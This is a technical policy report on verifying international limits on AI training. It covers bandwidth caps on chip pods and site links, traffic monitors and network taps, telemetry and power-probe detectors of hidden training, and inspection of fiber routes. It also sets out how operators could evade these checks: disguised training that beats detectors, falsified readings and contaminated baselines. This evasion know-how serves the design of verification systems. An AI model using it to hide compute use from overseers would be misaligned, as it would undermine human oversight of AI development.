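Pod limits are meant to cap how much data a group of chips, or pod, can exchange with the outside. Running a finished model sends little more than text in and out, while training sends gradients, which are vastly larger. A pod that can exchange only text-sized amounts of data can therefore answer requests but can't take part in a large training run. Under such a limit, the distance between sites doesn't matter, because pods in the same room are as restricted as pods on different continents.

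Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed an early version in 2024 called the "fixed set". The manufacturer would build each chip to communicate at high speed only with a set group of other chips. The restriction would be hard to remove because it is part of the hardware, but it couldn't be added to chips already in use.

Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea for existing chips. Their version uses networking equipment with a physical switch that allows either a normal speed, such as 400 Gbps, or a very low one. Inspectors visit at random and watch the switches through security cameras, without seeing the owner's models, data or code. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology.

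To choose the limit, they calculated what a pod of 128 H100s would send while training Llama 3.1-405B, which used pods of that size for most of its pretraining:

1. The gradient has 405 billion numbers of 16 bits, or about 810 GB.
2. A pod takes about 6.2 seconds to process its share of each batch, so synchronous training needs 131 GB per second in each direction.
3. Low-communication methods might make the data 100 times smaller and the exchanges 100 times rarer. That leaves 13.1 MB per second.
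4. Running the model at full speed needs at most 85 KB per second of incoming text.

They suggest a limit of 125 KB per second (1 Mbps) in each direction. This is about 100 times less than low-communication training needs and 1.5 times more than the text needs. They call the figure illustrative because it is based only on data parallelism and because multiplying the two savings in step 3 is a rough guess.

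At 1 Mbps, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so the switch would have to allow full speed periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. A pod could also send training results during those periods, but in 48 hours it would complete nearly 28,000 training steps, and the original DiLoCo experiments used at most 2,000 steps between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals, because a hidden device as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for low-communication training.

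Lucid Computing's 2026 design is looser. Each pod is one rack of 72 chips with a 1 Gbps connection, which is about 800 times as much bandwidth for the same computing power. Several other restrictions make up for this:

- The pod has only enough memory to run today's largest models. Training a model ten times larger would take the memory of 36 to 71 pods for each copy.
- A router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, so pods can't easily pass intermediate results to one another as a pipeline.
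- Web searches and other tools run outside the pod, which accepts only requests and returns only answers.

Lucid Computing, which is developing the system, has not tested its estimate of a 350-fold slowdown. The AI-generated analysis behind the estimate is also out of date in one respect, since it puts the largest published DiLoCo-type runs at about 10 billion parameters, a seventh of Covenant-72B's size. The estimated slowdown could fall to about 25-fold if the owner could choose which pods sat behind which router, so the company recommends that auditors assign the pods at random.

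The two proposals target different kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart want to stop pods from jointly training a model that fits in a single pod, such as Llama 3.1-405B. Lucid Computing wants to stop the training of models too big for one pod, and it doesn't claim to prevent the training of smaller ones. Its 1 Gbps cap is almost ten times the bandwidth Scher and Thiergart think low-communication training of Llama 3.1-405B would need.

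Scher and Thiergart's limit, however, is probably now too tight for the business it was meant to allow. Lucid Computing calculates that a modern rack can read about 450,000 tokens per second, which takes around 14 Mbps even without images. Either limit would also prevent operators from running the two phases of inference in different pods. With one of the newer models described earlier, 72 chips doing the first phase would send about 24 Gbps.

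If some training is still allowed, regulators would need to exempt the sites where it happens from pod limits. Because the equipment is easy to replace, a government can relax the limits once training is safe, but it can also abandon them as soon as it leaves the treaty.

### At what level does a link cap bite?

A cap on a site's outside links has to let commercial traffic through while stopping training. Synchronous training of frontier models across sites takes petabits per second, and commercial traffic takes gigabits to terabits, so a cap could be set between them. But low-communication training can need less bandwidth than either. Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo on a 12-billion-parameter model used 2 to 5 Gbps, and its simulation of a smaller model used 0.84 Gbps.

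The table shows how long the ten-site run would take under different caps. If nothing slows the links, the run trains a model with 10 trillion parameters in 19 days. The shorter times assume that sending data fully overlaps with computing and that the developer chooses the best batch size. The longer times assume neither.

| Cap on all traffic leaving a site | Time to send one step's gradients | Length of the run |
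|---|---|---|
| 100 Tbps | 2.9 s | 19 to 38 days |
| 10 Tbps | 29 s | 100 to 200 days |
| 1 Tbps | 290 s | 2.6 to 5 years |

One of these sites could finish the run alone in about 117 days, using smaller batches that need less text. A cap of 10 Tbps therefore removes almost all the benefit of linking ten sites, and 1 Tbps makes synchronous training across them pointless. An average Google cloud region capped at 10 Tbps would still have almost four times the capacity it needs for copying files, though its traffic would exceed the cap in about three years if it kept growing at its recent rate.

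Compression narrows the gap between a cap that slows training and ordinary datacenter traffic. If the developer sent gradients at 4 bits per number, as Gherghescu and colleagues proposed in their paper design, the run would take only 33 to 66 days under the 10 Tbps cap. To restore the cap's original effect, the regulator would have to lower it to 2.5 Tbps, which is no more than the average Google region already uses for copying data. The gap is wider for larger models and disappears for smaller ones. To double the length of Llama 3.1-405B's run, for example, the cap on a site's total traffic would have to be between about 0.9 and 2.7 Tbps.

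With low-communication training, the ten sites would each send about 1 Tbps if they exchanged 4-bit changes every 24 steps, or a quarter of that if they exchanged them every 100 steps. Neither a 10 Tbps cap nor a 2.5 Tbps cap would slow them. To do so, a regulator would have to set the cap below 0.24 Tbps, less than a tenth of what the average Google region needs for copying.

Sites that hold only AI chips could do most of their ordinary work at 10 Gbps. At that speed, exchanging the changes to a 10-trillion-parameter model takes two hours, while the 100 steps between exchanges take five minutes, so the ten sites training together would be slower than one site alone. To avoid the wait, they would have to train separately for about 2,400 steps at a time, slightly more than the 2,000 steps that the original DiLoCo experiments reached with far smaller models.

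A cap of a few terabits per second could block synchronous training of models with many trillions of parameters without much harm to commerce, at least for a few years. A cap of about 10 Gbps on AI-only sites could also hinder low-communication training of such models, but it would slow backups and prevent almost all split inference. Neither cap would stop low-communication training of a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, which could in principle run at a few gigabits per second. This matters mainly when the permitted sites are small, because a single site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could train that model by itself in about 15 days.

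### The objection from small hidden clusters

Rahman argues in MIRI's May 2026 modeling paper that bandwidth caps do little against a well-funded developer that trains across many small undeclared clusters, because ordinary internet connections are fast enough and too numerous to police. The paper recommends other measures:

- **Tracking chips.** Owners would report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. Training across many small clusters wastes computing, so it takes more chips than training in one place, and a registry that covers most chips leaves too few for it. Chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering timed challenges from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby.
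- **Whistleblowers.** Technicians have to install and repair the hardware in every cluster, and any of them could report it. MIRI's treaty offers rewards and protection to people who do.
- **Thresholds for computing power and memory.** Every cluster above either one has to register, as in MIRI's revised definition.
- **Inspections and intelligence work.** Governments could inspect suspicious places at short notice, and investigators could follow the money through forensic accounting. The longer a secret run lasts, the more chances they have to find it.

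Inspectors know the address and owner of a large declared site, so they can look for its fiber and fit meters to it, which they can't do for a cluster they don't know about. The owner would have to hide any extra links at a place that inspectors visit regularly. Rahman accepts that nobody can hide a site big enough for frontier training, and the number of large declared sites is manageable, probably on the order of a thousand worldwide.

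A developer could respond to a link cap by moving chips from its declared sites to small hidden ones. Rahman's simulations suggest that this would be inefficient for the largest runs, since replicas that train apart waste much of their computing, and slower connections add to the waste. A registry of the chips at each declared site would also show that chips were missing. A link cap would therefore be much more useful with chip tracking, which would need to begin before the cap, while most of the chips are still in large datacenters.

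## Can training traffic be told apart from other traffic?

Synchronous training is easy to recognize on a link between sites because hardly anything else sends so much data in both directions for weeks. Low-communication training is much harder to recognize because it can send less data than a site's backups or chatbot answers. Inspectors would have to rely on the timing and direction of the traffic, and an operator can change both. For more certainty, they would have to examine the data itself or the chips, which is more intrusive.

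### What a monitor can see on an encrypted link

Encryption hides the content of the traffic, but a monitor on the link can still record how much data passes, when, in which direction and often between which machines, because switches need readable addresses to deliver packets. Encrypting the whole link hides those addresses too, so the monitor can identify only the sites at each end of the link.

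The table compares what a monitor would record at one of the ten sites in the earlier example with other uses of a link. Together, the ten sites train a model with 10 trillion parameters.

| Activity | Data sent per hour | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 40,000 TB | A burst every 3 seconds | Equal both ways |
| Low-communication training, exchange every 100 steps | 110 TB | A burst every 5 minutes | Equal both ways |
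| Split inference, 10,000 chips with a newer model | 810 TB | Follows users' activity | One way |
| Backing up a petabyte a day | 42 TB | Scheduled, often at night | One way |
| Sending out a new model | 10 TB, once | Rare | One way |
| Text answers for a million users | 0.7 TB | Irregular | Mostly outward |

In synchronous training, an observer can work out the size of the model from the size of the bursts. Each site sends each neighbor 144 terabits per step, which is nine tenths of a gradient. At 16 bits per parameter, that implies 10 trillion parameters. If the chips send while they compute, the bursts merge into a nearly constant stream, but the volume stays the same.

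Traffic from low-communication training doesn't have to come in bursts, since Streaming DiLoCo spreads its exchanges out. That leaves symmetry as a possible sign of training, because each site sends about as much as it receives. Ordinary traffic can be symmetric too, for example when two sites back each other up.

### MIRI's test on four chips

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), published by MIRI in July 2026, describes a prototype that tests how much training and inference traffic differ. The prototype used two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100 Gbps link. A small program on each machine read the network counters every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

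They fine-tuned two small language models, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, across both machines. For comparison, they ran already trained models that generate text, images and short videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 MB per second, almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB per second |
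| Text generation | About 10 KB per second |

Traffic from video generation stayed below traffic from image generation, because each video takes so much computing that the machine rarely has anything to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second, plus an alert when more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic of a training run from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The run still triggered the alerts because its bursts were at least 150 times the limit. Blocking it would be harder. If the link were capped at 1 MB per second, sending 10 TB would take about 116 days, but sending 100 GB would take only 28 hours. That run trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Without compression, a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B would need about two months under the same cap for the same number of exchanges.

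The proposed limit is also high for the number of chips it covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested 125 KB per second for 128 H100s, or about 1 KB per chip, while the prototype allows 500 KB per chip. Even so, image generation came close to the limit at one request every two seconds, and a machine that kept up its peak rate would set off the hourly alert after 48 minutes.

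Sarbakysh and Moskvin list several drawbacks. The operator runs the monitoring software on its own machines and could falsify the readings, which makes this version "trivially spoofable". The monitor watched only the main network port and the connections inside each machine, and its readings, taken 15 seconds apart, miss short events. The limit doesn't prevent training inside a single group of chips, and it can't show which model a group is running. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small share of the parameters, so both may need much less traffic than the training in the test. The researchers left these cases for later work.

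The system needed no special hardware, and by one estimate a company could install it with a couple of person-weeks of engineering. It records only traffic volumes, so it reveals little about the operator's models or customers.

### What the test shows about links between sites

The prototype measured one job at a time on a private link between two machines. Its results support the premise of pod limits, that copies of a model exchange far less data when they answer requests than when they train together. This also holds for copies in different cities, since distance doesn't change the amount of data they exchange.

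The test doesn't show that the gap is as wide on a link between sites. Its ordinary training runs spread the model's parameters over both machines and sent both parameters and gradients at every step. Large sites would exchange only one combined gradient, so adding chips to a site increases its training traffic much less than its inference traffic.

A site with 100,000 chips running inference would produce 16 Gbps of traffic, by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough figures of 10,000 tokens per second per chip and 2 bytes per token. Synchronous training in the ten-site example averages 90 Tbps, about 5,600 times as much. Low-communication training needs about 240 Gbps, only 15 times as much as inference.

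Even that factor of 15 may not exist in practice, because services add a lot of formatting to each token. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note by nacicankaya, puts streamed answers at about 250 bytes per token. It estimates 600 Gbps of outside traffic for a site with 200,000 chips, which would be 300 Gbps for 100,000. On that estimate, a site would send less data when taking part in low-communication training than when serving customers.

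Limiting each machine doesn't limit a whole site enough either. A site with 50,000 machines like those in the prototype, each allowed 1 MB per second, could send 400 Gbps. That is more than low-communication training across the ten sites needs, so the limit has to apply to each small group of chips as a whole, as pod limits do.

The volume of traffic on a site's outside link can reveal synchronous training of a large model, but not low-communication training. Where the traffic comes from and goes is more informative, since chatbot answers go out to many users, while training traffic moves back and forth among a few sites of the same developer. But an operator who knows what inspectors look for can disguise these patterns, though this usually slows training or uses more bandwidth. A normal-looking link is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training over it.

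### Copying the traffic with network taps

A network tap copies the data on a link without interrupting it. A passive tap uses a piece of glass to divert a small part of the light in the fiber. An active tap receives the data and sends it on, which adds a little delay.

The tap can store a hash of each piece of data, along with the time, so it doesn't have to give inspectors any content. A hash is a short fingerprint that is practically unique to the data. The operator keeps the original data. If inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator has to produce data that matches it and show which declared work it belongs to. The operator can also tap the inspectors' tap to check that only hashes leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford's AI governance group, proposes a gateway of this kind for all traffic that enters or leaves a datacenter, but so far only as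 a schematic design.

Tapping ordinary traffic between a datacenter and the outside would be cheap. The estimate in nacicankaya is $885,000 for hardware that could handle 60 Tbps, 100 times the expected traffic of a 200,000-chip site. That is about 0.01% of what xAI's Colossus 1 datacenter cost. Taps inside a datacenter would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5% of the cost of the whole facility, and could record only a random sample of the traffic between chips. They would miss any traffic that stays within a copper-wired rack, and Google's pods of around 9,000 chips are big enough to train a frontier model without using the links that are easiest to tap.

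Links that carry synchronous training would cost more to record. At the same prices, a full set of taps for one of the ten training sites, whose links carry up to 2.2 Pbps each way, would cost about $65 million, or 2% of the site's cost. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training between sites wouldn't need the taps, because traffic on that scale would itself violate the ban.

Hardware for hashing network traffic is at an early stage. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes bench tests in which a 32-core server calculated hashes fast enough for a 400 Gbps link if packets were at least 1,500 bytes long. It could not keep up with the smallest packets, and a specialized Nvidia network processor reached only 162 Gbps. The company expects to need roughly one server per link and considers 1.6 Tbps links difficult with current hardware. At 400 Gbps per server, one direction of a 1.1 Pbps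 link would need 2,750 servers. The lower cost estimates assume reprogrammable chips, which stock exchanges already use to record trades but which Amodo Design had not yet tried for hashing traffic.

Encryption makes the recorded data harder to use. Normally the operator holds the keys and can give them to a secure checking facility after a session ends. Some newer Nvidia systems keep the keys inside protected hardware that even the owner can't read, and nacicankaya describes decrypting data from those systems afterwards as fundamentally difficult.

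### Recomputing a sample of the work

Hashes prove what data passed, but not what the chips did with it. To check that, inspectors can rerun a random sample of the recorded work, as in compute accounting. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design hosted by MIRI, combines the two methods. Taps collect the evidence, and isolated computers later check random samples of it to limit the extra computing.

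Suppose a fraction f of the recorded work is undeclared, and inspectors check n random pieces. The chance that they find at least one undeclared piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the work is undeclared, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding some of it. If 0.01% is undeclared, the same chance requires 30,000 checks. Sampling, like compute accounting, therefore works better for enforcing high limits than low ones. These figures assume that the taps record everything and that inspectors always recognize undeclared work when they check it.

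The second assumption is hard to meet. AI chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, and even a tiny difference changes the hash. For traffic between chips, nacicankaya suggests that taps could store the sampled data itself, so that inspectors can check whether the new result is close enough to it.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than computing. To rerun the work, the checking facility needs the operator's code, data and models, and both rival governments would have to trust that nothing leaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted datacenters among the projects that must start early, and says most of the methods it surveys need years of research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They think rules on datacenter computing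 can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, including installing purpose-built hardware in datacenters and building a facility that both sides have checked. Their plan assumes that training across many sites loses little efficiency, so it covers small datacenters as well as large ones.

### Reading the chips instead of the link

Inspectors could also check whether each chip is training, instead of inspecting the links. The extra computing that training needs for each token shows up in power use, temperature and memory activity.

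Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once per second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to identify which were training. The program was 98.2% accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. The readings contain no code, data or model parameters, and collecting them doesn't slow the chips.

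They then disguised training in 20 ways. The program caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips, even when it had not seen the disguise before. Against the hardest disguises, designed by someone who knew how the program worked, it caught only 43% to 87%. All these results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, which today's chips don't guarantee. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for signs of training in timing and memory behavior that inspectors could still use when they can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it.

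Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip and used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the method on only one chip, and it needs physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence at the site.

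*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but built its detector only from a recording of the declared work, with no examples of training. The detector flagged anything that didn't match the declared work. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The recording is the method's weak point. If it leaves out a permitted task, the detector raises alarms almost constantly, which inspectors will notice. But if the operator contaminates the recording with training, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

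| Method | Cost | What inspectors could learn | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic limit between groups of chips | A few weeks of engineering | Traffic volumes | Software prototype on four chips |
| Taps on a site's outside links | About 0.01% of the site for ordinary traffic | Hashes and times | Bench tests |
| Taps inside the site | 0.2–1.5% of the site | Hashes, perhaps samples of data | Paper designs |
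| Recomputing a sample | Little computing, plus a trusted datacenter | Potentially code, data and models | Years of research needed |
| Chip telemetry | Almost nothing to collect, but needs tamper-proof chips | Power, temperature and memory use | Tested on nine chip types |
| Current probe | A probe per chip and regular access | Power use in fine detail | Tested on one chip |

### False alarms and misses

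Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the 1 MB per second limit in MIRI's prototype, although the operator had done nothing wrong. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, judging traffic by its total over a longer period, or sending every model through a server that inspectors trust. Loading also differs from training because parameters travel only one way, while gradients travel both ways. Backups are harder to exempt because they happen all the time. According to nacicankaya, DeepSeek's storage system averages about 3 GB per second and peaks at 40 GB per second. That average is about the same as the traffic from the prototype's training runs.

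Small error rates cause many false alarms at a large site. If inspectors checked 100,000 chips once with Rahman and Tajdari's program, and none were training, it would still flag about 3,060 of them. Kimpson's detector would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour on the same number of chips.

Inspectors could cope with false alarms by counting flagged chips across the whole site. If the false alarms were independent, the count would typically vary by about 55 between checks, so 1,000 chips training in secret would stand out. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent. An operator who installs new inference software on every chip could set off alarms across the site at once, and inspectors would then need to see what the chips were computing to decide whether the software was the real cause.

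Reinforcement learning could escape several of these checks. A site that generates attempts for a model in training is running inference, so its chips and traffic look much like those of a site that serves customers. The main difference is that the site sends the text to another of the developer's sites instead of to users. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues more generally that knowing how much computing goes to training and how much to inference is not enough to rule out secret AI development, and that inspectors need to know what the work is for.

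## Can inspectors find and measure the fiber between sites?

Inspectors who can enter both sites could find the fiber between them and measure how much data it can carry. From outside, they could often find the fiber's route but not measure its capacity. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a scheme for inspecting the links between AI sites. Such a scheme would have to draw on the methods engineers use to test long fiber links, and on precedents from undersea cable regulation and arms control.

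### What is on the route

A link begins at a router, a large switch at the edge of the site's network. Small plug-in transceivers in its ports turn electrical signals into light. On links longer than about 10 km, each transceiver sends its own wavelength, and a terminal combines 64 or more wavelengths on one fiber. A second fiber carries return traffic. The fibers leave the building in cables, usually through a room where outside cables meet the site's own, and continue through buried conduits.

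Light fades as it travels through glass, so long routes need amplifiers. Meta's *ILA Evo* (2025), which describes the company's plans to redesign amplifier huts, gives a spacing of 80 to 100 km. The huts are small, fenced and unstaffed, with cooling units, batteries and a diesel generator. A 1,000 km route that the fiber company Zayo built from Oregon to Nevada has 13 huts, according to Data Center Frontier. In the ten-site example, where neighboring sites are 210 km apart, each link would have two. Links under about 150 km may have none. At the far end of a link, the same equipment separates the wavelengths and passes the data to another router.

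| Part | What inspectors could do | Evidence of capacity in use | Evidence of capacity in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router ports and plugs | Count them, read their rated speed, seal empty ports | Number of plugs times their speed | Empty ports, plugs in storage |
| Terminals | Attach a meter that counts wavelengths | Wavelengths lit | Unused wavelengths on lit fibers |
| Cable entry | Compare with building plans, photograph, seal unused fibers | Fibers connected to equipment | All other fibers |
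| Amplifier huts | Count the fiber pairs connected to amplifiers | Fiber pairs lit | Free racks, unconnected fibers |
| Far end | Repeat the count | Agreement with the near end | Equipment that the near end doesn't need |

Inspectors could count the wavelengths in each fiber by diverting a little of its light into a spectrum analyzer, which shows the wavelengths present but doesn't read any data. In the ten-site example, each site would have 42 lit fiber pairs, so inspectors would have 84 fibers to meter per site. Recording the traffic in just one direction of one link would take about 2,750 servers, by the estimate in the previous section.

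A lit wavelength sends a steady signal whether or not it carries useful data, so the analyzer shows how much capacity is switched on, not how much traffic is flowing. That is enough to check a cap that applies at every moment. To check a cap on average traffic, inspectors would need the routers' packet counters, which they could trust only if they controlled the equipment or had a second reading to compare them with.

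Inspectors could also check an unused fiber by sending a pulse of light into it and timing the reflections. This measures the fiber's length up to the first amplifier and shows any breaks or connections along that stretch.

Inspectors could get more information from the receivers at the end of a link. *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026) cites research on locating a fault along a multi-span route from the received signal alone. But the operator owns these receivers, so their readings are better for confirming a declaration than for catching a false one.

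### Why the route says little about the bandwidth

A single fiber pair carries 51.2 Tbps with the equipment Meta uses, about five times a cap of 10 Tbps. Even if inspectors established that only one pair connected two sites, they would not have shown that the sites obeyed the cap.

Nokia's *Scale-across networking* (2026) reports that cables with 288 fiber pairs used to be common and that new cables with up to 3,456 are becoming more common. A fully equipped 3,456-pair cable could carry 177 Pbps, about 30 times what a link in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example needs.

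Meta's New Albany cluster in Ohio has far more fiber than that. *Building the Backbone of AI* (Meta, 2026) describes a trench 14 to 20 feet (4 to 6 meters) deep with 36 conduits and room for more than 200,000 fibers on each path. If each of the 100,000 pairs carried one 800 Gbps wavelength, which is how Meta connects buildings up to 10 km apart, the path could carry 80 Pbps. With 64 wavelengths on every pair, it could carry about 5,100 Pbps, and the trench, cables and conduits would look the same.

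The cluster lies within a radius of about 5 km, so inspectors enforcing a cap on each campus might count it as one site and ignore these fibers. If the cap applied to each building, inspectors would have to check the fibers.

Amplifier huts are only slightly more informative. Meta's plans refer to a hut with 24 racks. Nokia says its newest amplifiers can serve 160 fiber pairs per rack, 40 times as many as old equipment, which implies that old equipment served about four per rack. The same hut could therefore support about 5 Pbps with old amplifiers or nearly 200 Pbps with new ones, if it had enough power and cooling. Inspectors would have to go inside to tell the difference. Huts also serve several companies, because fiber owners lease pairs to different customers along the same route.

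Inspectors could still use the huts to limit capacity on long routes. Meta notes that a hut with no room to grow constrains the whole route, so sealing a hut's empty racks would limit every link that passes through it. This would not affect links too short to need amplifiers. Inspectors would also have to visit regularly, because Meta wants to install new huts in only three to four days.

### Why terminals may be easier to check

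A limit on terminals and plugs fits a bandwidth cap much better than a limit on fiber does. Each site in the ten-site example needs about 2,700 plugs of 800 Gbps for its links to two neighbors. Under a cap of 10 Tbps it could have only 12, a difference an inspector could notice without calculating anything.

The equipment is also in a few rooms at sites the owner has declared, instead of under hundreds of kilometers of road. Meta protects its long links with optical switches that can move traffic to a second fiber path without using extra router ports, so an inspector who counted plugs instead of fiber would not mistake the spare path for additional capacity.

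However, the equipment is becoming smaller and harder to tell apart from the rest of the network. Meta used to convert signals in separate boxes beside the router. Each box drew up to 2 kilowatts and carried 4.8 to 6.4 Tbps, so filling one fiber pair took 8 to 11 boxes and up to about 20 kilowatts. It now takes 64 plugs of 10 to 15 watts each, which together draw less than 1 kilowatt. Meta can fit equipment for four fiber pairs in a rack that used to hold equipment for one. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about this equipment from power readings, since a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 120 megawatts.

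Very large links would be laborious to check by hand. A connection of 16 to 48 Pbps, as Meta plans between regions, needs 20,000 to 60,000 plugs at each end. Inspectors could ask the operator for an electronic inventory and check a random sample of ports against it. If 5% of the entries were false, they would usually find at least one by checking about 60 ports.

Buildings within a few kilometers of each other can connect using the same type of plug that connects racks inside a datacenter, and they need no terminals to combine wavelengths. Inspectors would have to trace each cable to see whether it leaves the building. Plug counts are therefore most useful for campuses tens of kilometers apart, where links use a distinct type of equipment.

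The United States has a precedent for regulating terminals separately from cables. *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft order from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed to license anyone who owns or operates the terminals of an undersea cable that lands in the country. Previously, companies that owned terminals but no share in a cable could fall outside the licensing rules. Converge Digest reports that the FCC adopted the order in June 2026. The order is meant to keep foreign adversaries out of critical infrastructure, so it does not limit bandwidth, but it establishes who is responsible for the equipment.

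### What can be seen from outside

Fiber routes generate a lot of paperwork. In *InterTubes*, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the long-distance fiber network of the United States from public documents. They began with the published maps of nine companies, then checked and extended them with permits, environmental impact statements, lease agreements and records of the right to lay cable along roads and railways. For example, an agency filing showed that AT&T, Sprint, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon shared the route between Los Angeles and San Francisco.

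The finished map has 273 cities, 542 conduits and 2,411 links, so an average conduit holds the links of four or five companies. Durairajan and colleagues say it is incomplete, and they left out the detailed networks within metropolitan areas. That is a large omission here, because many AI campuses that train together are likely to be tens of kilometers apart. The method shows who has a route and where, but not how many fibers each company uses or what it has connected to them. They had to build the map because the United States has no complete public register of fiber on land.

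Commercial announcements help in a similar way. Zayo has named the six new routes in its 8,000-mile program, including Omaha to Chicago and Columbus to Indianapolis, and ten existing routes where it is adding fiber. Several customers will share the capacity, so inspectors can't tell from the announcement who will use it.

Leases of dark fiber can be large enough to attract attention. Verizon's chief executive disclosed a deal worth more than $1 billion to connect Google's datacenters, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* (2026). But the price of dark fiber is a poor guide to its bandwidth, because the customer decides which terminals to attach. A lease of three fiber pairs, enough for about 150 Tbps, might also be too small to announce to investors.

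Satellite images can show trenching and new amplifier huts. The New Albany trench, 6 to 9 feet (2 to 3 meters) wide, runs along almost every road in a business park, and the city let the builders cut through a lane of traffic. Ordinary fiber trenches are much smaller. Images also show the digging but not how much cable is in the conduits. Meta got permission for all 36 conduits at the start and left some empty, so it can add cable later without a new trench. A program like Zayo's could likewise add a great deal of fiber along old routes with little new construction.

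Records of equipment purchases would be more useful for measuring capacity, because the plugs and terminals determine it. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' cooperation to see who bought them. Even then, purchases for one forbidden link would be hard to notice in a fast-growing market. Data Center Frontier reports that the fiber manufacturer Corning plans to expand its US production of optical connections tenfold and its fiber production by more than 50%.

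Inspectors could use this evidence to decide which sites to visit first. A new route between two AI campuses owned by the same developer would be a good reason to ask questions. But the evidence could not show that a link stays under its cap, and the absence of new construction would prove even less. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. They expect satellites and intelligence work to reveal the broad shape of a country's investments, but they expect that checking compliance with rules on computing will require the country's cooperation.

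### Undersea cables, microwave and satellites

Fiber on land is the only practical way to carry synchronous training of the largest models between sites. Undersea cables use the same technology but have far fewer fiber pairs. Companies reported 5.3 Pbps of available capacity on undersea cables licensed in the United States in 2022, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC aims to boost subsea cable development* (2025). That would not have been enough for one 6 Pbps link in Epoch AI's example. The FCC also cites an estimate of 1,835 Tbps for all international internet bandwidth in 2025, which is less than two links in the ten-site example would need.

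A developer who wanted to train synchronously across an ocean at this scale would therefore have to build new cables, and would need a license for them in the United States. Undersea links are probably the easiest kind to regulate, but also the least likely to be used for this kind of training.

Microwave links between towers typically carry up to about 10 Gbps. The lasers connecting current communications satellites carry on the order of 100 Gbps each, and the data still has to reach the ground by radio or by a laser that clouds can block. These figures are rough, and satellite links in particular are improving quickly. The table compares these capacities with the ten-site example, which needs about 1.1 Pbps per link for synchronous training and as little as 240 Gbps per site for low-communication training.

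| Carrier | Capacity of one | Needed for 1.1 Pbps | Needed for 240 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber pair on land | 51.2 Tbps | 21 | 1 |
| Undersea cable like MAREA | 200 Tbps | 6 | 1 |
| Satellite laser | About 100 Gbps | About 11,000 | 3 |
| Microwave link | About 10 Gbps | About 110,000 | 24 |

Satellites and microwave towers could not replace fiber for synchronous training even if they became 100 times faster. But they are already almost fast enough for low-communication training. A single microwave link could carry the 3.4 Gbps that this kind of training would need for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B. A cap meant to stop this would have to cover antennas as well as cables. Inspectors on the site could find most antennas, because antennas need a clear path to a tower or the sky.

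### How declarations and inspections could work

Rules on fiber links between sites could follow the usual pattern of arms control, in which each side declares what it has and the other side checks.

1. **Declaration.** The owner of each site lists every fiber and antenna that crosses the site's boundary, where it leads, and how much capacity is in use, planned and possible. Undersea cables again offer a model, since the FCC's *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026) cover available, planned and design capacity.
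2. **Checking the building.** Inspectors compare the site with its plans, preferably during construction, when cable entries are still visible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing this practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the designs of nuclear facilities for hidden rooms and piping.
3. **Counting and sealing.** Inspectors count the plugs that face outward, add up their speeds and seal the empty ports and unused fibers.
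4. **Metering.** Meters on the lit fibers report any additional wavelengths between visits. Cameras watch the cable entries and routers.
5. **Comparing records.** Inspectors match the two ends of each link with each other, and both with the records of equipment suppliers and fiber owners.

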